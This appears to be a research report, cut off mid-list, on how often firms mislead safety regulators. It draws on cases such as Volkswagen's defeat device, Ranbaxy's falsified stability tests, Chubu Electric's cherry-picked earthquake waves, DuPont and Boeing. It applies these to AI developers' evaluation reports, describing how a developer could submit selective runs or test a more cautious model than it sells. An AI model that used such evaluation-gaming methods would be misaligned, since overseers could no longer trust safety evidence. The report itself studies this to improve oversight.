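# How often firms mislead regulators, and what that implies for AI developers' safety disclosures

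## What does it mean to mislead a regulator?

A regulator is a public body that sets and enforces rules for an industry, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. Regulators get much of their information about a product from the company that makes it, because the company runs the tests, keeps the records and employs the people who understand the design. A company misleads a regulator when the information it provides is false or omits something that would change the regulator's assessment. The same problem now arises with companies that build advanced AI systems, because governments have begun to ask them how dangerous their models are.

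### Why regulators depend on the firms they regulate

Regulators could in principle gather the facts themselves, but it would cost a great deal. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told Congress that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees to stop relying on manufacturers' own certification tests (Connecticut Public, 2019). The FDA similarly relies on drug companies to test their own drugs, and its scientists then review the data.

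A regulator has to know how large a hazard is, what causes it, what could reduce it and what the remedy would cost. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) point out in *Seeking Truth for Power* that the regulated firm is often the best source for all of this. For example, an agency investigating tyre blowouts has to separate the effects of heat, underinflation and bad design, and most of the engineers who can do so work in the industry. Firms will readily share facts that help their case, but the regulator also needs the facts that hurt it, and the industry as a whole gains by withholding those. In a 1950 passage quoted at the head of the article, the US Supreme Court wrote that regulators must get information from those "who best can give it and who are most interested in not doing so".

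### Six ways to do it

Take an invented company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals. It must test 100 pumps for leaks and send the results to its regulator. It could go wrong in at least six ways:

- A false statement asserts something untrue. Nine pumps leaked, and the company reports three.
- An omission leaves out a fact that the reader needs in order to understand the rest. The company reports that no pump leaked, without mentioning that it cut the test from 24 hours to one.
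- A selective result is a true result that the firm picked because it looks good. The company runs the whole test five times and submits the best run.
- A late report arrives after the deadline. Pumps start leaking in hospitals in March, the law allows 30 days, and the regulator hears in November.
- Special preparation makes the tested product better than the one on sale. Engineers fit the 100 test pumps with seals that no customer will ever get.
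- A breach of a filed commitment is a failure to do what the firm told the regulator it would do. The company promises to retest whenever it changes its seal supplier, then changes supplier, skips the test and keeps quiet.

Every number in the selective and specially prepared reports could be correct, so they are hard to catch just by reading them. An inspector would need to see the other four runs to catch the first, and to test a pump bought from a hospital supplier to catch the second. The broken commitment may have been sincere when the company filed it. It becomes misleading once the company departs from it and lets the regulator go on believing that the commitment is being kept.

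A misleading disclosure is a statement to a regulator that is false, or that omits something needed to make it true in substance, whether or not anyone can show intent. Misreporting is broader and includes any false, incomplete or late report, even one caused by honest error. An accurate report filed eight months late is misreporting but not a misleading disclosure.

Misreporting is also different from breaking a safety rule. A company whose pumps leak more than the rules allow has broken a safety rule, but it hasn't misled its regulator if it reports the leak accurately. A company can also mislead its regulator about pumps that are sound, by making up figures for a test it never ran. Violations and false reports often occur together, because a firm that has broken a rule has a reason to hide it, but the number of violations is a poor guide to the number of false reports.

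Misleading a regulator also differs from misleading investors or the public. Listed American companies describe their main risks each year in a 10-K, a filing they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the benefit of shareholders. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines what companies disclose about AI in those filings, at a time when the SEC has warned against "AI-washing", or making misleading claims about a company's AI. An investor reading such a claim is deciding whether to buy stock, while a safety regulator has to decide whether a product may be sold or must be withdrawn, so a fact can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

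### What the law asks: two American standards

Laws differ on how much a firm must get wrong, and how much it must know, to have misled a regulator. Two American texts are near opposite ends of the range.

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, with a maximum of five years in prison in ordinary cases. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant "knowingly and willfully" made a false or fraudulent statement, that it was material, and that it concerned something within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The statement can be oral or written, sworn or unsworn, and it counts even if no law required it. It also doesn't have to go to the government, and one court applied the statute to falsified test reports that went to a private firm building a nuclear plant.

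The materiality requirement excludes trivial falsehoods. A false statement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision or was capable of influencing it. The jury asks what the defendant stated, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement could have influenced that decision. It need not have actually done so, and even a report that no official ever read can be material. If the regulator was deciding whether to approve the pump, reporting three leaks when there were nine is material, but misspelling the factory's address is not.

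Omissions are harder to prosecute because the Department of Justice has to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. Such duties come from statutes, regulations and government forms, so in practice liability often depends on whether the regulator thought to ask. Defendants can also argue that what they said was literally true. An appeals court reversed the conviction of a woman who had truthfully denied being convicted of several listed offences, although she had been convicted of a similar one. Courts construe this defence narrowly, however, and another court treated an accurate contract total as a false statement because fraud had inflated the contract.

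The appeals courts disagree about intent. Some require only that the defendant knew the statement was false. Others, and the Justice Department, require that the defendant also knew the conduct was in some general sense unlawful, and three courts add an intent to deceive. An honest mistake is not a crime under any of these readings.

An honest mistake can still violate the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), better known as 10 CFR 50.9, requires that whatever a licence holder or applicant tells the agency be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so a company is in breach even if its engineer takes every care and still gets an important number wrong. The word "complete" also covers omissions, so the NRC does not have to find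 a separate duty to disclose.

A nuclear plant's letters to the NRC about its past inspections were judged under both standards. The letters had to be complete and accurate whatever anyone at the plant knew, and the NRC (2006) faulted the first of them largely for leaving out that acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing parts of the reactor. In *United States v. Geisen* (attached to an NRC filing, 2010), an appeals court upheld an engineering manager's conviction over the letters. The trial judge had told jurors that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough to convict him, but that they could convict if he had known there was a high probability that the submissions were false and had deliberately avoided finding out. The evidence included photographs he had captioned as "representative", which showed far less residue than there was.

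Section 50.9 also requires companies to volunteer information. A company that identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days. A company violates this part of the rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a firm that never reaches that conclusion can stay silent without violating it.

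When a company finds an error in something it has submitted to a regulator, the consequences depend mostly on when it corrects the error. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Policy*, a company that promptly finds and corrects its own error, before the agency has relied on the information or raised a question about it, will generally face no action. If the correction comes later, the agency normally still takes some enforcement action. The NRC normally doesn't cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but that new information or better technology later showed to be wrong, provided the company corrects it once it learns of the problem. If a company discovers an error and doesn't correct it, the NRC may treat the original mistake as more severe. The agency reserves the label "material false statement" for egregious cases.

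### Why a list of caught firms cannot show how common this is

Suppose that firms file 1,000 safety reports in a year and that 100 of them are misleading. Inspectors, journalists and whistleblowers between them discover 20 of the 100, and the regulator penalises 5 of those 20. Three different rates describe this:

| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Misleading reports as a share of all reports, discovered or not | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
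| Detection rate | Discovered cases as a share of misleading reports | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Enforcement rate | Penalised cases as a share of discovered ones | 5 of 20, or 25% |

The true share of sound reports is 90%, but someone who reads only the penalty notices sees five cases in a thousand reports and might conclude that it is 99.5%.

Suppose instead that only 25 reports are misleading, but the regulator is much better at detecting them and still discovers 20. Prevalence is then 2.5% and the detection rate is 80%. The regulator discovers 20 cases in both scenarios, so we can't tell from that number which one is true.

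Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, put this formally for American companies that the SEC has cited for accounting misconduct. On the assumption that nobody innocent is caught:

prevalence = share of firms caught ÷ detection rate

The data give the share of all reports that were caught misleading, but prevalence is that share divided by the detection rate, which the data don't give. The detection rate must be at least as high as the share caught, since otherwise prevalence would exceed 100%. If 2% of reports are caught, prevalence could be anywhere from 2%, if every misleading report is detected, to 100%, if one in fifty is. Narrowing that range requires outside knowledge of how detection works, or an assumption about it. Hahn and colleagues state their assumptions openly and vary them.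 A rival method produces a single estimate by assuming a specific statistical model of cheating and getting caught. In their simulation, the rival method was much more accurate than theirs when its model was correct, but that is a strong assumption to make about behaviour that nobody has observed.

The list can also give a false picture of which firms mislead regulators. Suppose half of the 1,000 reports come from large firms and half from small ones, with 50 misleading reports in each half. Large firms attract more inspectors and journalists, so 18 of their 50 misleading reports are discovered, compared with 2 of the small firms' 50. Large firms then look nine times as dishonest on the list, although both groups misled regulators equally often. Hahn and colleagues note that a study of caught firms finds the traits that predict getting caught. This selection bias affects any collection of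 known scandals.

Real records have the same defect. In the commercial database behind *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026), only about a third of companies have any recorded sign of misconduct since 2007. Coverage varies with a company's size, country and sector, so the study treats the other two thirds as unknown rather than clean. The American government does not measure corporate crime rates, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, which instead uses proxies such as banks' suspicious activity reports and whistleblower complaints to the SEC, though a complaint does not prove an offence.

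The best evidence that much misconduct stays hidden comes from firms' own records. In *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, Soltes (2019) obtained confidential records from several large multinationals and found, on average, more than two internally substantiated cases of financial misconduct per firm per week, far more than public enforcement figures show. These cases cover all kinds of financial misconduct in very large organisations, so the rate cannot be applied to false safety reports.

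### The AI developers' version of the problem

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify them by the amount of computing used in training; a US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers base their safety claims on model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. A developer usually publishes the results with the model in a system card, which also describes the safeguards. A safety framework is a more general document that explains how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the underlying idea, which is that developers set risk thresholds in advance, tie specific precautions to each, and are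 ready to pause if those precautions are not in place. Frameworks vary in practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most other companies do.

An AI developer is in much the same position as the pump maker. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what governments would want to know, including current training runs, evaluation results, near misses and failures of internal safety procedures. Nearly all of this information originates inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes checking as done largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators contracted to test the finished product. All six kinds of misreporting have counterparts in AI development. For example, a developer could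 submit the most reassuring of several evaluation runs, or test a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells.

A firm can also shape the evidence long before it writes a report. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four ways of doing this. The examples here are hypothetical.

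- Information generation concerns what research the firm does and how. A developer might decline to test for an ability it would rather not find.
- Information visibility concerns who gets to see the results, inside the firm as well as outside. Managers might restrict a worrying result to a small team, so that the staff who write to the regulator never learn of it.
- Perceived credibility concerns how far people trust the evidence. A firm might pay for a critique of an outside researcher's finding.
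- Information acknowledgment concerns whether the firm admits, even to itself, that a risk exists. Staff might keep describing a result as inconclusive, so that it never crosses a threshold in the safety framework.

They argue from incentives and from other industries' records, and they don't measure how often AI developers behave this way. They do identify a weakness in the rules on false statements. A firm that withholds a bad result may be breaking a duty to disclose, but a firm that never runs the test has no result to disclose, and one that never acknowledges a danger may never trigger a duty like the NRC's two-day notice. These last two firms would not necessarily add to the 100 misleading reports in the example, so even a perfect estimate of how common such reports are could miss them.

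## How have firms falsified the tests and data they submit?

Investigators have reconstructed in some detail how Volkswagen, Ranbaxy, Southern Water, two insulation makers and the Japanese utility Chubu Electric produced misleading test evidence. Each firm exploited at least one of four weaknesses: the test procedure was predictable, the firm chose the sample, the firm kept the raw data, or the item tested differed from the item sold.

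### Volkswagen's defeat device

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a car's emissions before the model can be sold in the United States. The manufacturer tests the car itself, driving it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed, published pattern of speeds, and submits the results. For its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen submitted results within the legal limits.

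James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, admitted when he pleaded guilty that he and his colleagues had realised soon after starting work on the diesel engine, in about 2006, that it could not meet both customers' expectations and the stricter American emissions limits. They used software that detected when a car was being tested. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers, follows a known pattern of speeds and is not steered. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

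Volkswagen's laboratory readings were real, but its applications omitted software that the rules required it to disclose. The software detected the standard test by its predictable procedure, so the EPA would have noticed nothing however often it repeated the test.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published their results in May 2014, about six years after the first of the rigged cars went on sale. Volkswagen then blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update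 that didn't solve the problem. It admitted to rigging the cars only in September 2015, when regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 diesels.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* lists three offences, which were conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and gives the maximum fine as twice the gross gain or loss. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. American judges sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two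 of them prison terms.

### Ranbaxy's stability tests

To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company must show the FDA that patients absorb it much as they absorb the original, and that it will last until its expiry date. To check how long the drug lasts, the company stores samples at a controlled temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy, a large Indian manufacturer, sent the FDA annual reports giving the dates and results of such tests.

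Ranbaxy reported false dates for many of its drug tests. When its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, it admitted to false statements in its 2006 and 2007 reports about several antibiotics made at Ranbaxy's plant in Dewas, India. Staff had tested some batches weeks or months later than the reports stated. They had done other tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when the tests should have been months apart. They had also kept some samples in a refrigerator instead of the prescribed chamber. Three tests of the same batch in one week will naturally agree, so a drug that deteriorates over months can appear stable in the reports.

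Ranbaxy could do this because the FDA received a summary of dates and results, while the laboratory records that would have contradicted it stayed at the plant in India.

In 2004 Dinesh Thakur's boss at Ranbaxy asked him to check the data behind the company's drug applications around the world, and he found fabrication across many products and countries. He resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005. Nobody has established when the practice began, so it is unknown how long it went undetected. The government took another eight years to obtain a guilty plea. The false reports in that plea date from after Thakur's tip, so Ranbaxy was still misleading the FDA while the agency was investigating it.

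The subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013). The criminal part of the settlement was $150 million, made up of a $130 million fine and a $20 million forfeiture (Bloomberg Law, *Generic Firm Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Cases Over Rx Manufacturing*, 2013). The other $350 million settled civil claims under the False Claims Act and similar state laws (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Those claims concerned bad drugs that government health programmes had paid for, so Ranbaxy paid considerably less than $500 million for its false statements alone. Prosecutors charged no individual executive. Thakur, who had sued on the government's behalf, received about $48 million of the settlement.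 Ranbaxy's parent company replied that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013).

### Southern Water's empty outlets

Southern Water, which serves the south-east of England, took its own samples of treated water on dates fixed in advance. Two regulators relied on these samples to judge how well the company was treating sewage. The Environment Agency sets limits on what each treatment works may discharge, and Ofwat, which regulates water companies' prices, imposed financial penalties for poor performance.

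Southern Water reported better compliance than it had achieved. When a sample was due at a treatment works that might fail, staff stopped or diverted the outflow, sometimes by carrying sewage away in tankers, so there was nothing to sample and no failure to record. Ofwat called these artificial no-flow events. The scheme worked because the company controlled the sampling and its staff knew the dates.

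The practice lasted from 2010 to 2017. In June 2017 Ofwat sent Southern Water a detailed request for information about possible breaches of its licence (Ofwat 2019). The company discovered the sampling irregularities itself that November, but only because it was gathering the material to answer Ofwat's request.

Ofwat set a fine of £37.7 million for Southern Water, then cut it to £3 million in recognition of the company's efforts to put things right, including its offer of about £123 million in customer rebates. According to Wallin, in *Breakdown*, £91.2 million of the rebates corresponded to performance penalties that the company had avoided through its false figures, and about £32 million was further payment for the failures. Most of the package therefore just took back what Southern Water had gained, leaving it about £35 million worse off than if it had reported honestly.

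The sources also disagree about the size of the penalty relative to turnover. Ofwat's press notice puts the whole package at 6.7% of the company's wastewater turnover, while Wallin applies that figure to the original £37.7 million fine. Wallin's version must be right, because a £126 million package at 6.7% would imply wastewater turnover of nearly £1.9 billion, far more than Southern Water earns from water and sewage together. On Wallin's figures, wastewater turnover was about £560 million, so the final fine was roughly 0.5% of it and the whole package about 22%.

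Ofwat left it to the Environment Agency to determine whether there had been environmental harm or whether anyone had committed a crime. In 2019 a court convicted five employees of obstructing agency officers who were trying to collect records. In 2021 another court fined the company £90 million for illegal sewage discharges, not for the false reports.

### The insulation makers in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry

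A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry found that plastic-cored cladding panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. Its final report, published in September 2024, also found that Celotex and Kingspan, two makers of the insulation behind the panels, had misled the market about their fire tests.

Official guidance for buildings taller than 18 metres gave builders two main options. They could use insulation that hardly burns or show that the complete wall had passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414. In that test, technicians build a section of wall several metres high, light a timber fire at the bottom and measure the temperature further up. A pass covers only the exact combination of materials tested.

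Kingspan passed such a test in 2005 with one wall containing its K15 insulation. It changed the product's composition in 2006 but kept using the 2005 result to sell the new version, as though the pass covered tall buildings generally. Later tests of walls containing K15, including one in 2007, went badly. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 test report until October 2020.

Celotex failed a test in early 2014. For its second attempt that May, it added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards where they would help most, and fitted thinner cladding over them so that the surface looked even. The wall passed, and Celotex marketed the insulation, under the name RS5000, as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres. It left the boards out of its description of the tested wall. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, also left them out of its report, and the Inquiry found it complicit.

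In both cases the product tested differed from the product sold, and an independent laboratory that was supposed to prevent this did not. The manufacturers' evidence reached the authorities indirectly, through the laboratory and through organisations that certify building products, and local building inspectors relied on the certificates. The insulation cases therefore differ a little from the others, because neither firm was filing reports with a safety regulator as Ranbaxy was.

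Both firms' conduct came to light only after the fire. Celotex reviewed its records and disclosed the discrepancy in January 2018, and Kingspan withdrew its old test report during the Inquiry. The Inquiry had no power to punish anyone, and police have been investigating possible crimes separately. Celotex says a later independent test of the wall described in its marketing met the safety criteria. Kingspan has apologised for what it calls historical failings, and points to the Inquiry's finding that the cladding panels were the main cause of the fire's spread.

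### Chubu Electric's earthquake data

Chubu Electric closed its Hamaoka nuclear plant in 2011 at the Japanese government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. The plant stands on a stretch of coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. To restart two of the reactors, the company had to convince Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority that they could withstand the strongest shaking likely at the site.

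The company estimated the shaking by computer simulation. The simulations use random numbers, so a single imagined earthquake can produce many different patterns of shaking, or waves, and the company needed a fair way to pick one. In January 2019 it told the regulator that it generated 20 waves for each scenario and took the one closest to their average as representative. Its staff had in fact been doing something else since 2012 at the latest, as the company admitted in Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), the summary of a report to the industry ministry and the regulator. They used two methods:

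- They generated many sets of 20 waves, each with its own representative, and kept the set they preferred.
- From 2018 they also worked backwards. They picked the wave they wanted from a large pool, for example the 2,000 waves in 100 sets, and then chose 19 companions whose average made it look typical.

An invented example shows why the second method is so much more powerful. Suppose a single figure could describe a wave's strength, and that the waves average 1,000 gal (a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gal) with a standard deviation of 200. The averages of honest sets of 20 waves will have a standard deviation of only 200/√20, or about 45 gal. Someone who makes 100 sets and keeps the lowest will typically get an average of about 890 gal, or 11% too low. Someone who can choose freely among all 2,000 waves can assemble a set that averages less than 500 gal. Real waves are more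 complicated, because they shake in three directions and at many frequencies, but the second method still has the same kind of advantage.

The company's own account fits this. In May 2018 the regulator asked it to consider an additional fault near the plant and to assume that earthquakes there could start at a depth of 5 kilometres instead of 8, which meant stronger shaking. The first method no longer produced a suitable wave, and staff turned to the second, looking for waves within the company's existing design limit. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, Kamisawa (2026) guesses that the aim was to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal of horizontal shaking. The highest horizontal figure Chubu Electric gave for the additional fault was 1,115 gal.

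By March 2026 the company had found the first method in at least 105 of 225 cases and the second in three, though staff put the second figure at 80. It could not yet classify 77 cases. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that in September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225. It is less clear how much this changed the final result. In March the company said it had been unable to confirm how the methods affected the waves it selected.

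Staff in the department had objected since August 2018 that the documents for the regulator did not describe what the company was doing. Senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The regulator approved the 1,200 gal estimate in September 2023. ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* reports that the regulator learned of the problem only in February 2025, when a whistleblower came forward. The company had filed its first restart application 11 years earlier.

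The concealment depended heavily on the company keeping the raw data. The regulator began asking questions in May 2025, and for five months Chubu Electric answered with technical explanations. On 30 October the regulator asked to see the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. These contained traces of both methods, and on 18 December the company admitted the problem. Kamisawa argues convincingly that the regulator should have checked the supporting data from the start.

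The regulator's secretariat also found that the company had overwritten data after the investigation began. The regulator's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), and the company apologized in response.

Chubu Electric withdrew its restart applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. The outside committee did not link either man directly to the manipulation, but it found that top management had harshly reprimanded the responsible team over the review's slow progress (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*, 2026). In November the industry ministry ordered the company to produce an improvement plan covering the manipulation and two unrelated matters. The company itself took action against individuals. It asked seven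 former executives to return part of their pay, including half of two years' salary from a former head of nuclear civil engineering, the largest request (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). It also made two employees resign and suspended four (日本時事新聞, *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions a fine. The commercial damage was much larger than any of the sanctions. Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric expected a special loss of around 380 billion yen, mostly because it had to write down assets at a plant whose future was now uncertain. That is roughly a tenth of its annual revenue.

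### How long it took, who found it and what it cost

The evidence of these falsifications came from on-road measurements, employees, a catastrophe and, in two cases, documents that the firm had to retrieve because a regulator asked for them. No regulator discovered any of the falsifications by reading what the firm had submitted. Each period below runs from the first misleading use or submission to its exposure by someone outside the responsible team.

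The final column leaves out compensation and commercial losses, which can be far larger than the penalty. Volkswagen also agreed to spend many billions of dollars buying back cars and compensating their owners. The percentages are based on Volkswagen's 2016 revenue (about $240 billion), Ranbaxy's 2012 revenue (about $2.3 billion) and Southern Water's wastewater turnover for 2017–18.

| Firm | Weakness in the test | Years undetected | Source of discovery | Penalty on the firm | Share of annual revenue |
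|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Predictable procedure | About 6 | University researchers' road measurements | $4.3 billion | About 2% |
| Ranbaxy | Raw data not submitted | Unknown (employee's tip in 2005) | Employee | $500 million | About 22% |
| Southern Water | Sample controlled by the firm, on known dates | About 7 | Company's search for records the regulator had requested | £3 million fine and £123 million in rebates | 0.5% for the fine, 22% for the package |
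| Kingspan | Tested product differed from the one sold | About 14 | Company withdrew the test during the Inquiry | None from the Inquiry | None |
| Celotex | Tested wall differed from the one described | More than 3 | Company review after the fire | None from the Inquiry | None |
| Chubu Electric | Sample chosen by the firm, raw data not submitted | About 11 | Whistleblower, then a request for original reports | Improvement order, no fine reported | None |

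## How have firms withheld hazards they knew about?

Volkswagen wrote special software and Ranbaxy invented test dates, but DuPont, Boeing, Facebook and Cruise misled regulators mainly by leaving information out, which takes less effort and is harder to prove deliberate. Suppose an engineer at the pump company knows that its pumps leak in cold rooms, but the compliance officer who writes to the regulator doesn't. The officer's report is misleading, but the officer hasn't concealed anything. It becomes concealment if the officer knows and keeps quiet, or if the engineer reads the report and lets it go out anyway. It therefore matters who wrote each statement and what they knew at the time.

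### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that stays in human blood for years, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows that the EPA already has the information. This duty applies to the company as a whole, regardless of intent. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005) sets out the EPA's case that DuPont broke this rule for nearly 20 years, which DuPont denied.

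In March 1981, 3M, which supplied the chemical PFOA, warned DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in newborn rats, a result that later studies could not reproduce. DuPont tested the blood of eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and her baby's umbilical cord blood contained 0.055. The baby was normal, but the chemical had evidently passed from mother to fetus. That December, someone at the plant wrote to DuPont's Delaware office about a mother who had asked whether PFOA was more dangerous to a baby's liver than to an adult's. In March 1982, DuPont told the EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats but left out the human result.

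DuPont also found PFOA in local drinking water in 1984. Four years later an employee, Tony Playtis, reported 2.2 parts per billion in a sample from his home. In June 1991 DuPont set itself a guideline of 1 part per billion, which it says was provisional until 1992. In August 1991 it measured 3.9 parts per billion at a household tap. According to the EPA, the company considered reporting the water results that summer and decided against it.

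In a January 2000 letter, Andrea Malinowski, a senior counsel at DuPont, told a lawyer at General Electric that DuPont had concluded after a review that the results were not reportable, partly because it had told the EPA in 1990 that PFOA was in the local public wells. DuPont had also said in the 1990 document that it was buying the wells, which the EPA says gave the impression that the problem was contained. The replacement wells, 2.7 miles from the plant, turned out to contain PFOA too. The EPA also says that it rejected the 1990 document as deficient, and that DuPont dropped the sentence about the wells when it resubmitted the document.

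In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont sent some, but again left out the 1981 blood result. Whoever wrote the reply may never have seen that result, which was on a single page from 16 years earlier. But by September 2000 DuPont's lawyers had reviewed the page and given it to the other side in a lawsuit, and they still didn't send it to the EPA. Robert Bilott, the lawyer suing DuPont over the water, sent it in March 2001. In 2004, while the EPA's first complaint was pending, DuPont obtained blood results for twelve local residents. They averaged 67 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population, and the EPA again got the results from Bilott.

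DuPont mostly disputed what it had to report. It argued that the cord-blood result only confirmed what the rat data had shown, and that a single measurement of exposure was not "toxicological" because it gave no information about harm. It pointed out that the EPA had not asked for *all* known information. On the water, it cited a panel, including EPA scientists, that considered 150 parts per billion safe, and it claimed protection under a 1991 EPA amnesty for unreported studies. The argument about the water is better than the one about rats, which is unconvincing because the EPA had no human data of this kind and rats and people clear PFOA at very different rates. Judge Barbara Gunning left most of these questions for a hearing, but she called it untenable for a company to decide by itself what was relevant and withhold the rest without telling the agency.

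DuPont settled with the EPA in December 2005, so the hearing never took place. The company agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. Its general counsel told CBS News that DuPont could have litigated for years but wanted to move on.

The maximum penalty for withholding the cord-blood result alone was $183.8 million, at up to $27,500 a day for 7,204 days. Nakayama explained that the EPA doubted it could get that much. If a judge had found that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the maximum would have fallen by a factor of 30, to $6.1 million. Counting only the five years before the complaint would instead have cut it to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both points, the maximum would have been about $550,000.

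The settlement was still the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) report in *The Devil they Knew* that it came to less than 2% of one year's revenue from PFOA. They read 39 internal industry documents and concluded that manufacturers knew by 1970 that chemicals in this family were highly toxic when inhaled. Bilott had gathered the documents for his lawsuits, so they are good evidence of what the firms knew but can't show how often chemical companies in general stay silent.

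### Boeing and the 737 MAX

When the FAA reviews a new airliner, some officials decide whether the design is safe, and others, in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decide how much training pilots need. The group relies on the manufacturer to describe the aircraft's systems accurately. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to qualify on the MAX by taking a computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training.

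The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing originally designed it for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly, and its technical pilots described it that way to the FAA's training officials. Engineers later extended it to low speeds, such as those just after take-off. Others at Boeing told the FAA's design officials about the change, but Boeing kept it from the training officials.

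Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the FAA's training officials. In November 2016, after the flight-control system MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator session, he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Taken at face value, the messages suggest that neither had known before that day that MCAS could activate at low speed. Two months later, however, Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, saying that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA published the report in July 2017 with no mention of MCAS.

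The training officials learned how MCAS really worked after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine. Another $500 million went to the families of the crash victims, and most of the rest went to airlines. The Justice Department accepted that senior management had not helped with the deception, and the only person it prosecuted was Forkner, one of the two pilots.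 His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against the company lasted much longer:

- In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight. That May prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.
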